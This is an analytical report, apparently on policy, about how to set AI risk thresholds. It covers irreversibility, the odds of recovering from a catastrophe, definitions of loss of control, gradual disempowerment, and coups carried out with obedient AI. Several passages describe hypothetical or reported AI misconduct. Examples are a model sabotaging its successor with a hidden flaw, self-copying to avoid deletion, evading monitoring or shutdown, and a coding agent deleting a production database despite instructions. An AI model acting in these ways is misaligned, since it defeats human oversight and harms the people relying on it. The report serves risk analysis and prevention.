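A decision-maker who mainly fears permanent loss can tolerate a higher chance of catastrophe, and so allow more capable AI, if people would probably rebuild afterward. The capability limit falls as recovery becomes less likely, even if the immediate damage would be the same. If the chance of recovery drops from 95% to 80%, the chance that a catastrophe causes permanent loss rises from 5% to 20%, making it four times as likely.

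### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who write about AI risk use "irreversible" for three different things:

- a harm that nobody can undo, such as any death
- a harm that nobody can stop once it has begun, such as the spread of a highly contagious virus
- a loss from which civilization cannot rebuild

An event can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The deaths from a poison gas attack are permanent, but the gas disperses and society carries on. An uncontainable pandemic may kill 20 million people, yet most countries may recover within a few years. A gradual handover of decisions to AI may kill nobody, and people could halt it at almost any stage, yet it may end in a permanent loss of human influence.

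A threshold for harms that nobody can undo would cover almost every harm, including a single fatal accident with a self-driving car. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that in a trivial sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Readers of a safety framework therefore need to know which sense of "irreversible" it uses.

### Reversibility in developers' thresholds

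OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria. Meta's earlier framework has a criterion with the same name. Because of the "or", an immediate harm can meet the criterion even if society recovers fully. For example, an AI-assisted attack on payment systems that costs $300 billion in a week would meet it even if engineers restored everything by the end of the month. A harm that builds up over ten years would meet it only if no feasible remedy existed.

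The criterion also covers some dangers before anyone is hurt. OpenAI describes AI self-improvement as "potentially irremediable" because capabilities could accelerate in hard-to-track ways, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. The acceleration itself would not injure anyone, but by the time its consequences appear, it may be too late to regain oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "velocity and irreversibility" as one of four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. Such risks typically give little warning before they appear in full, so developers may have no time to react and must rely on prevention. This reasoning concerns harms that nobody can stop, even if civilization could easily rebuild afterward. However, the Forum is inconsistent, because it also describes safety frameworks as covering risks that are "severe and irreversible", which would exclude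 the attack on payment systems.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives another reason for prevention. Older industries gradually became safer by learning from accidents, but an irreversible or global disaster may leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

These criteria tend to leave out slow harms that people could in principle repair. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same revision that introduced its criteria. It said persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, without specifying which one they failed, and argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. A slow loss of public trust would be unlikely to meet the reversibility criterion in any case, because governments and companies could still act against it.

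People do not always apply a feasible remedy, or even notice that they need one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes "latent" risks, in which many people take part in an activity without knowing that it does harm, usually because the harm is indirect or delayed. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realized that it caused disease.

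A remedy can also become unavailable over time. If hospitals came to rely on AI for diagnosis, they could easily go back to human doctors in the first few years. Twenty years later, most of the doctors who could teach the skill would have retired. The harm would become irremediable only then, when it is too late for a threshold to prevent it.

### Sabotage that nobody notices

Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, which applies the idea of reversibility to a probability. The company explains that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed.

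Suppose an AI model plants a hidden flaw in its successor, which raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. If engineers find and remove the flaw after a month, it adds less than 0.02 percentage points of risk. If nobody finds it for 30 years, it adds nearly 6 points, more than 300 times as much.

Whether a company can reverse sabotage depends on its monitoring as well as on the model. With better code review, a model needs more skill at deception before its sabotage can last, so the capability limit rises. Anthropic expects developers to rely at first on evidence that their models aren't capable of such sabotage. As that becomes harder to show, developers would probably add restrictions on access, closer monitoring and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive.

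Noticing the sabotage may not be enough to recover from it. If a model copied itself to computers around the world, engineers might find out within minutes and still be unable to delete every copy. Anthropic's word "generally" allows for such cases.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki set out how catastrophe and permanent loss are related. By permanent loss, they mean human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization or permanent disempowerment. In words, their formula is:

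Chance of permanent loss = chance of catastrophe × chance of failing to recover + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so it holds whatever the numbers are. Recovery here means avoiding all three kinds of permanent loss. If everyone survived a conflict with AI but lived under its control forever, humanity would not have recovered.

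Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and permanent loss can happen only after such a catastrophe. If recovery is 95% likely, the chance of permanent loss is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. If recovery is only 80% likely, it is 2% × 20%, or 0.4%. In the second case, a government that tolerates a 0.1% chance of permanent loss would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by a factor of four, from 2% to 0.5%.

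| Chance of recovery | Permanent loss if catastrophe is 2% likely | Highest chance of catastrophe that keeps permanent loss at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.0002% | No limit |
| 97% | 0.06% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 2% | 0.1% |

If the chance of catastrophe rises tenfold with each generation of AI, cutting the acceptable chance to a quarter lowers the capability limit by about 0.6 generations. If the chance only doubles with each generation, the same cut lowers the limit by two generations.

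The first row shows the problem with a threshold that counts only permanent loss. When recovery is 99.99% likely, even a certain catastrophe leaves the chance of permanent loss at 0.01%, well within the limit, although billions of people might die. A government would surely want a separate limit on the chance of catastrophe. If that limit is 1%, it is the stricter one whenever recovery is more than 90% likely, and further improving the chance of recovery then doesn't allow more capable AI.

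Permanent losses that need no catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, use up part of the tolerance. If the chance of such losses is 0.08%, 0.02% of the 0.1% tolerance is left for catastrophes. The highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is then 0.4% if recovery is 95% likely and 0.1% if it is 80% likely. If the chance of such losses were 0.15%, they alone would exceed the limit, and recovery measures such as seed banks and bunkers would not help against them.

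The average chance of recovery can fall even as the risk of permanent loss falls, because preventing milder catastrophes makes severe ones a larger share of those that remain. Suppose the 2% consists of a 1.5% chance of a worldwide power failure, with recovery 98% likely, and a 0.5% chance of an engineered pandemic, with recovery 86% likely. Together they give a 0.1% chance of permanent loss and an average chance of recovery of 95%. If a safeguard prevented every such power failure, the chance of permanent loss would fall to 0.07%, but the average chance of recovery would also fall, to 86%, because only the pandemic would remain. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the combined risk rather than the chance of recovery alone.

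They also warn that failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Rome took about 1,400 years to surpass its ancient peak population, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarizes the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Anyone who declared the city's decline permanent after 500 years would have been wrong.

### Prevention, response and resilience

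Cotton-Barratt and colleagues split the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. The chance of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Their e includes cases in which survivors never recover and die out much later, but not those in which they live on indefinitely in a ruined or oppressed world. It is therefore narrower than the chance of failing to recover.

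A government can respond to poor prospects of recovery without relying only on limits to AI capability. Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, which gives an extinction risk of 0.1%. If food reserves shrink and e rises to 20%, the risk becomes 0.4%. The government could bring it back to 0.1% by cutting c to 2.5%, perhaps through less capable AI or stronger safeguards. It could instead halve both c and g, for instance by combining better safeguards with faster vaccine production.

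Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the probability that people can halve the most times with the available money, and ignoring the size of each cut in percentage points. In the example, five points off c would halve the risk, while five points off g would reduce it by only a quarter. A probability near 100% is often hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid struck the Earth, hardly any response could keep the damage local, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids and secure food production.

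A hostile AI might push e close to 100% as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a deliberate attempt to reach everyone, whether by people or machines. Such an attacker can anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them. Prevention and response would then have to provide most of the protection, and a capability limit is one of the main tools of prevention.

The formula works best if each layer is a separate obstacle, but one failure can weaken several layers at once. An AI system that ran hospitals, power grids and emergency communications could damage response and resilience together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such interactions. They also point out that two catastrophes in quick succession could cause extinction even if neither would alone.

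### Would the survivors live?

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the New York Review of Books, he asked whether the moral difference was greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. Parfit thought it was greater between the two wars, because extinction also prevents all future generations. His argument depends heavily on the survivors recovering. If they soon died out, the two wars would have nearly the same result.

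Beliefs about recovery also affect which catastrophes people try to prevent. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* describes a disagreement between people who consider preventing collapse a top priority and people who think recovery is already so likely that extinction or dystopia deserves more attention. The second group could accept a higher severity level for AI because it expects civilizational damage to be temporary.

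Luisa Rodriguez has studied the question in more detail than almost anyone. In her article on whether a collapse would soon wipe out the survivors, she examined three cases:

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
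| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

One of her reasons is that survivors would have a "grace period" in which they could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm. The more people had died, the longer the supplies would last for the rest. Between one and two billion people already practise subsistence farming, so many of the survivors would not need to learn it from scratch.

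Rodriguez's other main reason is that survivors would live in many separate places. If eight million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died out would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, although she finds it implausible that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

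It is reasonable to assume that the groups' chances of survival are independent when the threats are droughts and local epidemics, but not when an AI is searching for survivors. If it could find and kill one group, it could probably use the same method on the next. Rodriguez's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI-assisted disaster that ends by itself than for one in which a hostile AI is still operating. Even if survivors could grow food, they might not be able to regain control from such an AI.

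### Would they rebuild?

Survival is not enough for recovery. After the worst kind of collapse, people might have to repeat both the agricultural and the industrial revolution.

Rodriguez considered whether people would redevelop farming and industry after a catastrophe, in a rough draft from 2019 and 2020 that she published more than two years later. She expects that they would develop farming again, because it began independently in several regions once the climate had stabilized. Industrialization is harder to judge because it happened only once. Some historians think that ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing, which would suggest that it wasn't a fluke. Others think Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention.

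Survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors, including books, scrap metal and engines they could take apart. Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in a good case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a bad one. She told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that her best guess was a couple of thousand years at most.

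To turn these recovery times into odds, she assumed that recovery would fail only if a natural disaster wiped people out first. She estimated the yearly chance of such a disaster at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. A recovery that took 3,700 years would then have about a 0.4% chance of failing. She put the overall chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

Most of the uncertainty is in the assumption behind the range, so the range is less precise than it looks. People could also fail to recover because they remained stuck with simple technology, fought repeated wars or faced a climate unsuited to farming. Rodriguez later thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely than she had in the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time. She warned that parts of the draft were probably substantially wrong.

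Two philosophers are also fairly optimistic. Toby Ord expects that even a severe pandemic would leave enough survivors to rebuild eventually, according to a review of *The precipice* in Undark (2020). MacAskill concludes in his book, according to a summary by A Happier World, that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died. The remaining 80 million would match the world population in about 2500 BC, but they would have far more knowledge and equipment. The main worry is that survivors might need coal to industrialize again, and the easily accessible deposits are disappearing.

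History offers encouraging examples of recovery, but none from a worldwide collapse. Hiroshima had limited train services and a working bank within days of the atomic bombing, and regained its population within a decade. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death in about two centuries. But no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of humanity, and Hiroshima was part of a country that still functioned. After a worldwide collapse, no outside region could send engineers and food.

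Haydn Belfield, who has also written about collapse, commented on the video that an unrecoverable collapse was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be worse than today's. A society that regained electricity under a lasting tyranny would count as a success in Rodriguez's calculation but possibly as a failure in Sienicki and Sienicki's.

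*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* raises a related objection, that regaining advanced technology once does not restore humanity's original chance of flourishing in the long run. Suppose that chance is now 80%. After a catastrophe, humanity has a 95% chance of recovering its technology, but then only a 60% chance of flourishing, because it has fewer resources and has to survive the invention of dangerous weapons a second time. The overall chance of flourishing falls from 80% to 57%. That is a relative loss of 29%, nearly six times the 5% chance that humanity fails to recover its technology.

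The case for recovery is strong enough to show that mass death and permanent loss are different severity levels, but too weak to justify a loose limit on AI. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 95% chance of recovery from an 80% chance, yet the acceptable chance of catastrophe is four times as high at 95% as at 80%.

### Caution before the probabilities are known

Irreversibility can be a reason to wait even when nobody knows how likely the harm is. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Development is irreversible, but people who preserve the area can still develop it later, when they know more about what it is worth. Keeping that choice open has a value, known as option value, even for someone who is neutral about risk.

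Sunstein built his irreversible harm principle on this idea. When regulators are unsure how likely an irreversible loss is, he argues, they should be willing to pay to keep their options open while they learn more. How much they should pay depends on the stakes, so the principle doesn't automatically justify a ban.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A company can release an AI model now or study it for a year first. If the model is safe, releasing it now brings $100 billion in benefits, and waiting reduces that to $90 billion. If it is dangerous, its release causes an irreversible loss of $500 billion. The year of study would show for certain whether it is safe. If the chance of danger is 10%:

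- Releasing now is worth 90% × $100 billion − 10% × $500 billion, or $40 billion.
- Waiting is worth 90% × $90 billion, or $81 billion, because the company would release only a safe model.

Releasing now looks worthwhile by itself, but waiting is worth about twice as much. Waiting is better as long as the chance of danger is above about 2%.

Suppose instead that the harm is reversible. The company would notice the problem, withdraw the model and repair all the damage for $20 billion. Releasing now is then worth $88 billion, which is more than waiting is worth. The company should wait only if the chance of danger is above one in three. Two experts who put the chance of danger at 5% and 50% would both recommend waiting if the harm is irreversible, but they would disagree if it is reversible.

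The argument holds only if people learn something during the delay. If the study revealed nothing and the company released the model a year later anyway, waiting would be worth only $31 billion. Pausing without a research plan may therefore be worse than releasing the model immediately.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Sunstein acknowledges that forgoing a technology can also cause irreversible losses. If a one-year delay in releasing AI also delays a cure by a year, the later release cannot bring back the patients who die in the meantime. If the delay in the example cost $60 billion instead of $10 billion, waiting would be worth $36 billion, slightly less than releasing now.

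A delay may also close off options. Anthropic argues against stopping unilaterally partly because responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and might find it hard to catch up again. A permanent ban on advanced AI could be a much larger mistake if people later needed the technology to survive some other threat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list a society's permanent loss of its ability to adapt to new circumstances as one route to extinction.

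These objections are weaker against a short delay than against a permanent ban, because the technology can still be used after a delay. Their strength against a delay depends on the severity of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a one-year delay causes 100,000 deaths because cures arrive later. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay prevents more expected deaths among people alive today than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by just over 0.001 percentage points. If the harm is an attack that would kill 5,000 people, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents, even if it stops an attack that was otherwise certain.

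## When does a loss of human control count as permanent?

A loss of human control is permanent if people no longer have any realistic way to regain it. Usually nobody can confirm this until long afterward, and the leading official definitions of loss of control don't require permanence. The European Union's definition, read literally, covers mistakes that AI systems already make. But neither that definition nor the one in the International AI Safety Report clearly covers a dictator whose AI obeys every order.

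### Two official definitions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The wording comes from *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's rules on systemic risk. Losing any one of the three abilities meets the definition, which sets no minimum for how long the loss lasts or how hard it is to reverse.

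The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, is much stricter. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's entire production database (the live data that its software ran on) after explicit instructions not to change anything. Under a literal reading of the EU code, this was a loss of control because the company couldn't reliably direct the agent. The incident doesn't meet either version of the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was easy. The report's 2026 edition discusses present-day misbehavior of this kind separately, as a reliability problem.

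If the deleted database counts, today's systems are already past the threshold, and a capability limit based on the EU's definition would rule out tools that many companies use every day. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this. Under the code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. When in doubt, readers are supposed to interpret the code's list of risks with those criteria in mind. One deleted database would not meet them, though the same fault might if it occurred in an agent that ten thousand companies used.

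Even this narrower reading doesn't require permanence, because the code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk, not as an essential one.

The Safety Report's new wording also changes which cases count. Suppose an AI system copies itself around the world, and engineers know they can remove it by shutting down the internet for a month. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so the case meets the 2026 definition but not a literal reading of the 2025 one. Now suppose engineers spend a week with no idea how to remove the system, then find an easy fix. There was no clear path during that week, but regaining control turned out to be neither impossible nor extremely costly.

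*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase, "no clear path to regaining control". It explicitly includes cases in which people passively cede control, which the Safety Report's chapter on loss of control sets aside.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates losses of control that are "extremely costly" to reverse from those that are "impossible" to reverse. Only the second kind is permanent, and he notes that even a permanent loss need not lead to extinction or catastrophe. People might live on indefinitely in a world that is worse than it could have been. Anyone who bases a threshold on the Safety Report's definition, which includes both kinds, therefore needs to specify which they mean.

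### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to clarify the term "loss of control" by studying what researchers describe when they use it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 gave enough detail for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction. The others involved pandemics, war, damage to infrastructure, a cyberattack, economic disruption and manipulation of people.

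They rated each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including any further harmful actions by the AI. They then distinguished three degrees:

| Degree | Description | Estimated cost | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | Above $1.4 billion, short of existential catastrophe | 8 |
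| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The $1.4 billion line is the highest economic threshold in the 2011 US risk assessment for disaster planning, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues take the empty first row as evidence that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small incidents. But the cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, so a $10 billion line would have sorted them the same way. The scenarios therefore support a line below $30 billion, but not the specific figure of $1.4 billion.

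Persistence is also different from the chance of recovery. Stix and colleagues compare halting a harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. If an AI started a war and people ended it within a month, the harm would have low persistence even if the ruined cities took a century to rebuild.

In practice, the severity and persistence axes measure the same thing. The scenarios included so little information about persistence that Stix and colleagues used each one's economic cost for both ratings, which puts every scenario on a diagonal line. Suppose one AI causes $50 billion of damage in an afternoon before engineers switch it off, and another causes the same damage over 20 years because nobody can remove it. Each would score about 73 out of 100 on both axes, although only the second is persistent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence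 can differ, but consider them close enough for the 12 scenarios.

A bigger gap for the question of permanence is that Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because it was too uncertain for their method. They suspect that extinction is overrepresented among the concrete scenarios because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. A peaceful and permanent takeover in a growing economy has no obvious cost, so applying the method mechanically could place it below $1.4 billion, next to the deleted database, even though they intended their highest degree for existential catastrophes.

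### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could lose its influence without a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental AI progress could lead to an existential catastrophe, as people lose influence over the systems society depends on.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions currently need people. Citizens influence institutions openly, for example by voting, but also by taking part in them, because an institution that depends on people's work and thought has to take some account of what they want. As AI replaces human labor and thinking in more areas, both kinds of influence could weaken.

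As a hypothetical example, suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue. A general strike threatens most of its income, so the government has a strong reason to negotiate. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work, and taxes on wages provide only 5%. People still have the right to strike, and no AI has disobeyed anyone, but the government can now ignore a strike and lose little revenue.

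*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to meet their basic needs. It stresses that this kind of risk has no single agent or defining event behind it. A threshold based on incidents would therefore fail to detect it.

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People might still be alive and prosperous after such a loss. Handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself make the loss permanent. People can still take those decisions back if they keep the right to overrule AI, have something to replace it with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

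People could lose these means one at a time, as hospitals would in the earlier example once their experienced doctors had retired. Reversing course might also be possible but ruinous for a country, because rival countries would keep their AI and overtake it. Every country could then prefer a world with more human influence but be unwilling to move first.

The chance of reversing a loss of control may shrink so gradually that the loss doesn't become permanent in any particular year. Suppose people have a 10% chance per year of reversing the loss, and this chance halves every five years as their skills and bargaining power fade. At the start, they have about a 64% chance of ever reversing it. If they haven't done so after 10 years, the chance has fallen to 22%, and after 20 years to 6%. Observers who knew these figures could still reasonably disagree about when the loss became permanent.

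*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption behind such scenarios that AI progress will continue without interruption. The objection is fair, since a long pause would give institutions time to adapt and preserve some jobs in which people are still needed. But a pause would not return the influence people had already lost, and AI that was already good enough could continue to spread during it.

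Researchers also disagree about whether people could recover from gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls the drift in the scenario "effectively irreversible". Gruetzemacher treats it as an accidental loss of control that people could reverse at extreme cost. There is little evidence for either position, because no society has yet depended on AI to this extent.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

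A small group, such as politicians, generals or executives of an AI company, could also use AI to take power from everyone else. People who attempt a coup normally need thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of those people's work, the group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

AI could also remove many of the usual ways a dictatorship ends. Machines would not defect over unpaid wages or shame, and constant surveillance could expose a revolt before it began. Even the dictator's death might change little if the AI systems kept following the old instructions. Foreign rivals would remain, however, so a coup in one country would not disempower humanity unless AI also gave that country lasting dominance over the others.

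A dictatorship's permanence is a matter of degree. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has only about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime has about a 99% chance of lasting a century and a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. People living under the second regime would have no reason to call it temporary, even though it could still fall.

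It's doubtful that a coup by a group using its own AI counts as a loss of human control. The group can direct, modify and shut down the AI, so the coup doesn't meet the EU definition. It doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition either, which requires the AI to be "outside of anyone's control". The EU code includes concentration of power among the examples companies should consider when they look for risks, but lists it separately from loss of control. Such a coup is better described as disempowerment, because nearly everyone loses influence over the future while a few people keep it.

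The definitions and a death-toll rule give different verdicts on the cases so far:

| Case | EU code, read literally | Safety Report, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Rule for more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a database | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| AI that people can remove only by shutting down the internet for a month | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count literally, because the path is clear | Depends on deaths from the AI or the shutdown |
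| Gradual disempowerment | Doesn't count while people can reliably direct, modify and shut down each model | Outside the chapter on loss of control | Counts if there is no clear path back | May not count |
| Coup with obedient AI | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Depends on the violence |

A coup could still turn into a loss of control. The plotters would have to trust AI with the army and the police, and they would have few people left to check what it was doing. If the AI had hidden goals, it would have an unusually good opportunity to take over. Someone worried only about AI takeover therefore has a reason to worry about coups too.

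The risk of a model escaping control and the risk of a coup can require different capability limits. Engineers can make a perfectly obedient model more capable without increasing the risk that it escapes control. But such a model is ideal for a coup, and an off switch doesn't protect the public if the plotters control it. A developer could therefore meet a strict threshold for loss of control and still build a model too dangerous to give to its own leaders without outside checks.

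### Could people regain control?

Gruetzemacher thinks people could regain control in many cases, because AI systems depend physically on data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. An AI needs all five to operate worldwide, so people could stop it at that scale by cutting off any one, although it might survive locally with fewer. His argument relies on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system can't get around, so it doesn't require people to outwit the AI.

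After stopping the AI's activity, people would still have to find and remove any dormant copies before relaxing their measures. A hostile system might leave such copies on devices around the world and start again once the power returned. Shutting down the power supply would itself do enormous harm, so governments might hesitate for too long, especially if they weren't sure the AI was hostile.

The argument is strongest for a rogue AI that still needs infrastructure under human control. It weakens as AI systems take over the power plants and the robots that maintain them, and would largely fail for self-sufficient AI. It also applies poorly to a coup, because the plotters' human guards and machines would defend the same data centers. Under gradual disempowerment, people might be physically able to switch everything off but then be unable to feed themselves.

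According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts argue that humans will never lose control of AI, either because AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behavior. Monitoring would be less useful against a slow handover of control that people had approved at every step.

Gruetzemacher argues that better preparation can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, if power stations have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, an AI needs to be more capable to make its control permanent. A threshold tied to permanent loss of control could then allow more capable AI, but one tied to the EU's definition might not change, because a model that nobody can reliably direct meets that definition however well people have prepared.

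### Thresholds based on early signs

A threshold that requires proof of permanence can't protect anyone. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, gives a severity scale for loss of control. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures are ineffective. If a government first intervened at level 5, its measures would, by definition, not work.

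The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, so it wants people to watch for early indicators. Stix and colleagues similarly call it a "creeping problem", because people may be unable to tell when control was lost. Their definition of loss of control excludes deviations, but they note that some deviations could be warnings of worse to come. The deleted database can therefore be useful evidence about the danger of losing control, even if the incident is far too small to count as a loss of control.

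Each route to a permanent loss has its own early signs:

- **Rogue AI:** a model evades monitoring, resists shutdown or copies itself without permission.
- **Gradual disempowerment:** hospitals, utilities or ministries can no longer do their work without AI, or no longer have anyone who could learn to.
- **Coup:** a few people can direct a large AI workforce in secret, and no one else can refuse or check their orders.

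Developers can test models for the first of these signs, but the second requires testing institutions. For example, a power company could switch off its AI once a year and measure how long its staff could keep the grid running. If they managed for a month in 2027 but only an hour in 2032, the company would have evidence that reversal was becoming harder, long before anyone could call the change permanent.

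Acting on early signs means acting on many false alarms. Suppose a sign appears in 100 cases, of which 5 would lead to a permanent loss and 95 would resolve themselves. Waiting until a loss is permanent prevents none of the 5. Restricting AI whenever the sign appears prevents all 5 but also restricts useful AI in the other 95 cases. If each restriction does equal harm, acting early is worthwhile if a permanent loss is more than 20 times as bad as one restriction. Almost anyone would agree that humanity's permanent disempowerment is that bad, but a failure that people could fully repair in a month might not be.

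Relying on early signs of a rogue AI lowers the capability limit, because a model can show those signs well before it could take permanent control. A limit on each model's capability may do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, however. The loss of control could become permanent with a model no more capable than the one it replaced, if hospitals, banks and ministries had come to rely on it more. To prevent this, a government would also have to limit how much these institutions depended on AI.

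## Which severity level should the limit be tied to?

No single severity level works well for every decision about AI. Tying the limit to a low level can block useful AI over fairly small harms, while tying it to a high or existential level leaves attacks that kill hundreds of people to weaker rules. Using several levels, each with its own response, avoids much of this, but somebody still has to decide where each level begins and how much risk to accept there.

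### A low bar

A disaster that kills fifty people requires less capable AI than one that causes a civilization to collapse, so it will probably come first. It is also easier to study, because researchers can measure how much a model helps novices make a poison in a laboratory, but they can't run an experiment on extinction.

Regulators in other industries already act on harms this small. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used their practice to criticize Anthropic's original 2023 policy. It took the policy's definition of a catastrophe to be an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It concluded from the literature on other industries that the highest tolerable frequency of such an event is between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion a year. The frequency that regulators find broadly acceptable is generally a hundred times lower. IAPS thought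 Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that.

It also recommended that Anthropic measure the absolute increase in risk rather than the relative one. A model that doubles a one-in-a-billion risk adds far less risk than one that raises a 1% risk by a tenth, to 1.1%.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and dropped the death toll, so the critique no longer applies. It was mainly an argument for a lower risk tolerance, since IAPS kept the 1,000 deaths and asked for a smaller probability. Its range of probabilities is also wide enough to include both the British and Dutch criteria for industrial sites, which, extended to 1,000 deaths, are one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year. The example of other industries therefore supports more caution but not a specific limit.

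Critics of a low bar reply that it would block useful systems. Suppose a billion people ask a model for health advice, and each year it makes a fatal mistake for one in ten million of them. That is 100 deaths a year, so a limit of 50 deaths would stop the model even if it saved thousands of people by sending them to a doctor in time. A low bar also divides a safety team's attention among more kinds of harm. A team of 40 that has to examine 20 kinds has two people for each.

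A supporter of a low bar can answer that crossing it only has to trigger a filter or a published risk assessment. This is a good answer, but it means giving up the idea that the low bar should be the limit on capability.

### A high bar

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, needed special treatment. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning "not to water down the focus" by applying similar standards to much weaker technology. OpenAI later decided to track only severe harms, following the same reasoning that safety researchers are scarce and should work on the worst outcomes.

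The strength of this argument depends on how deaths are distributed across events. If AI disasters followed the pattern of terrorist attacks, a team that ignored events with fewer than 5,000 deaths would miss about 84% of the expected deaths from events that kill at least fifty people. If they followed the much flatter pattern of chemical and biological attacks, the team would miss less than 0.1%. The case for a high bar is therefore much stronger for engineered pathogens than for AI-assisted bombings.

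The main danger of setting the limit very high is that a model may cross it before anyone can show that it has. OpenAI suspected on 7 August 2026 that Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold, and confirmed it 25 days later. The delay did no known damage, but a developer might not have 25 days if a model could defeat human oversight. The evidence is also weaker for more severe harms, because evaluators can test the first steps towards a catastrophe far more easily than the last ones.

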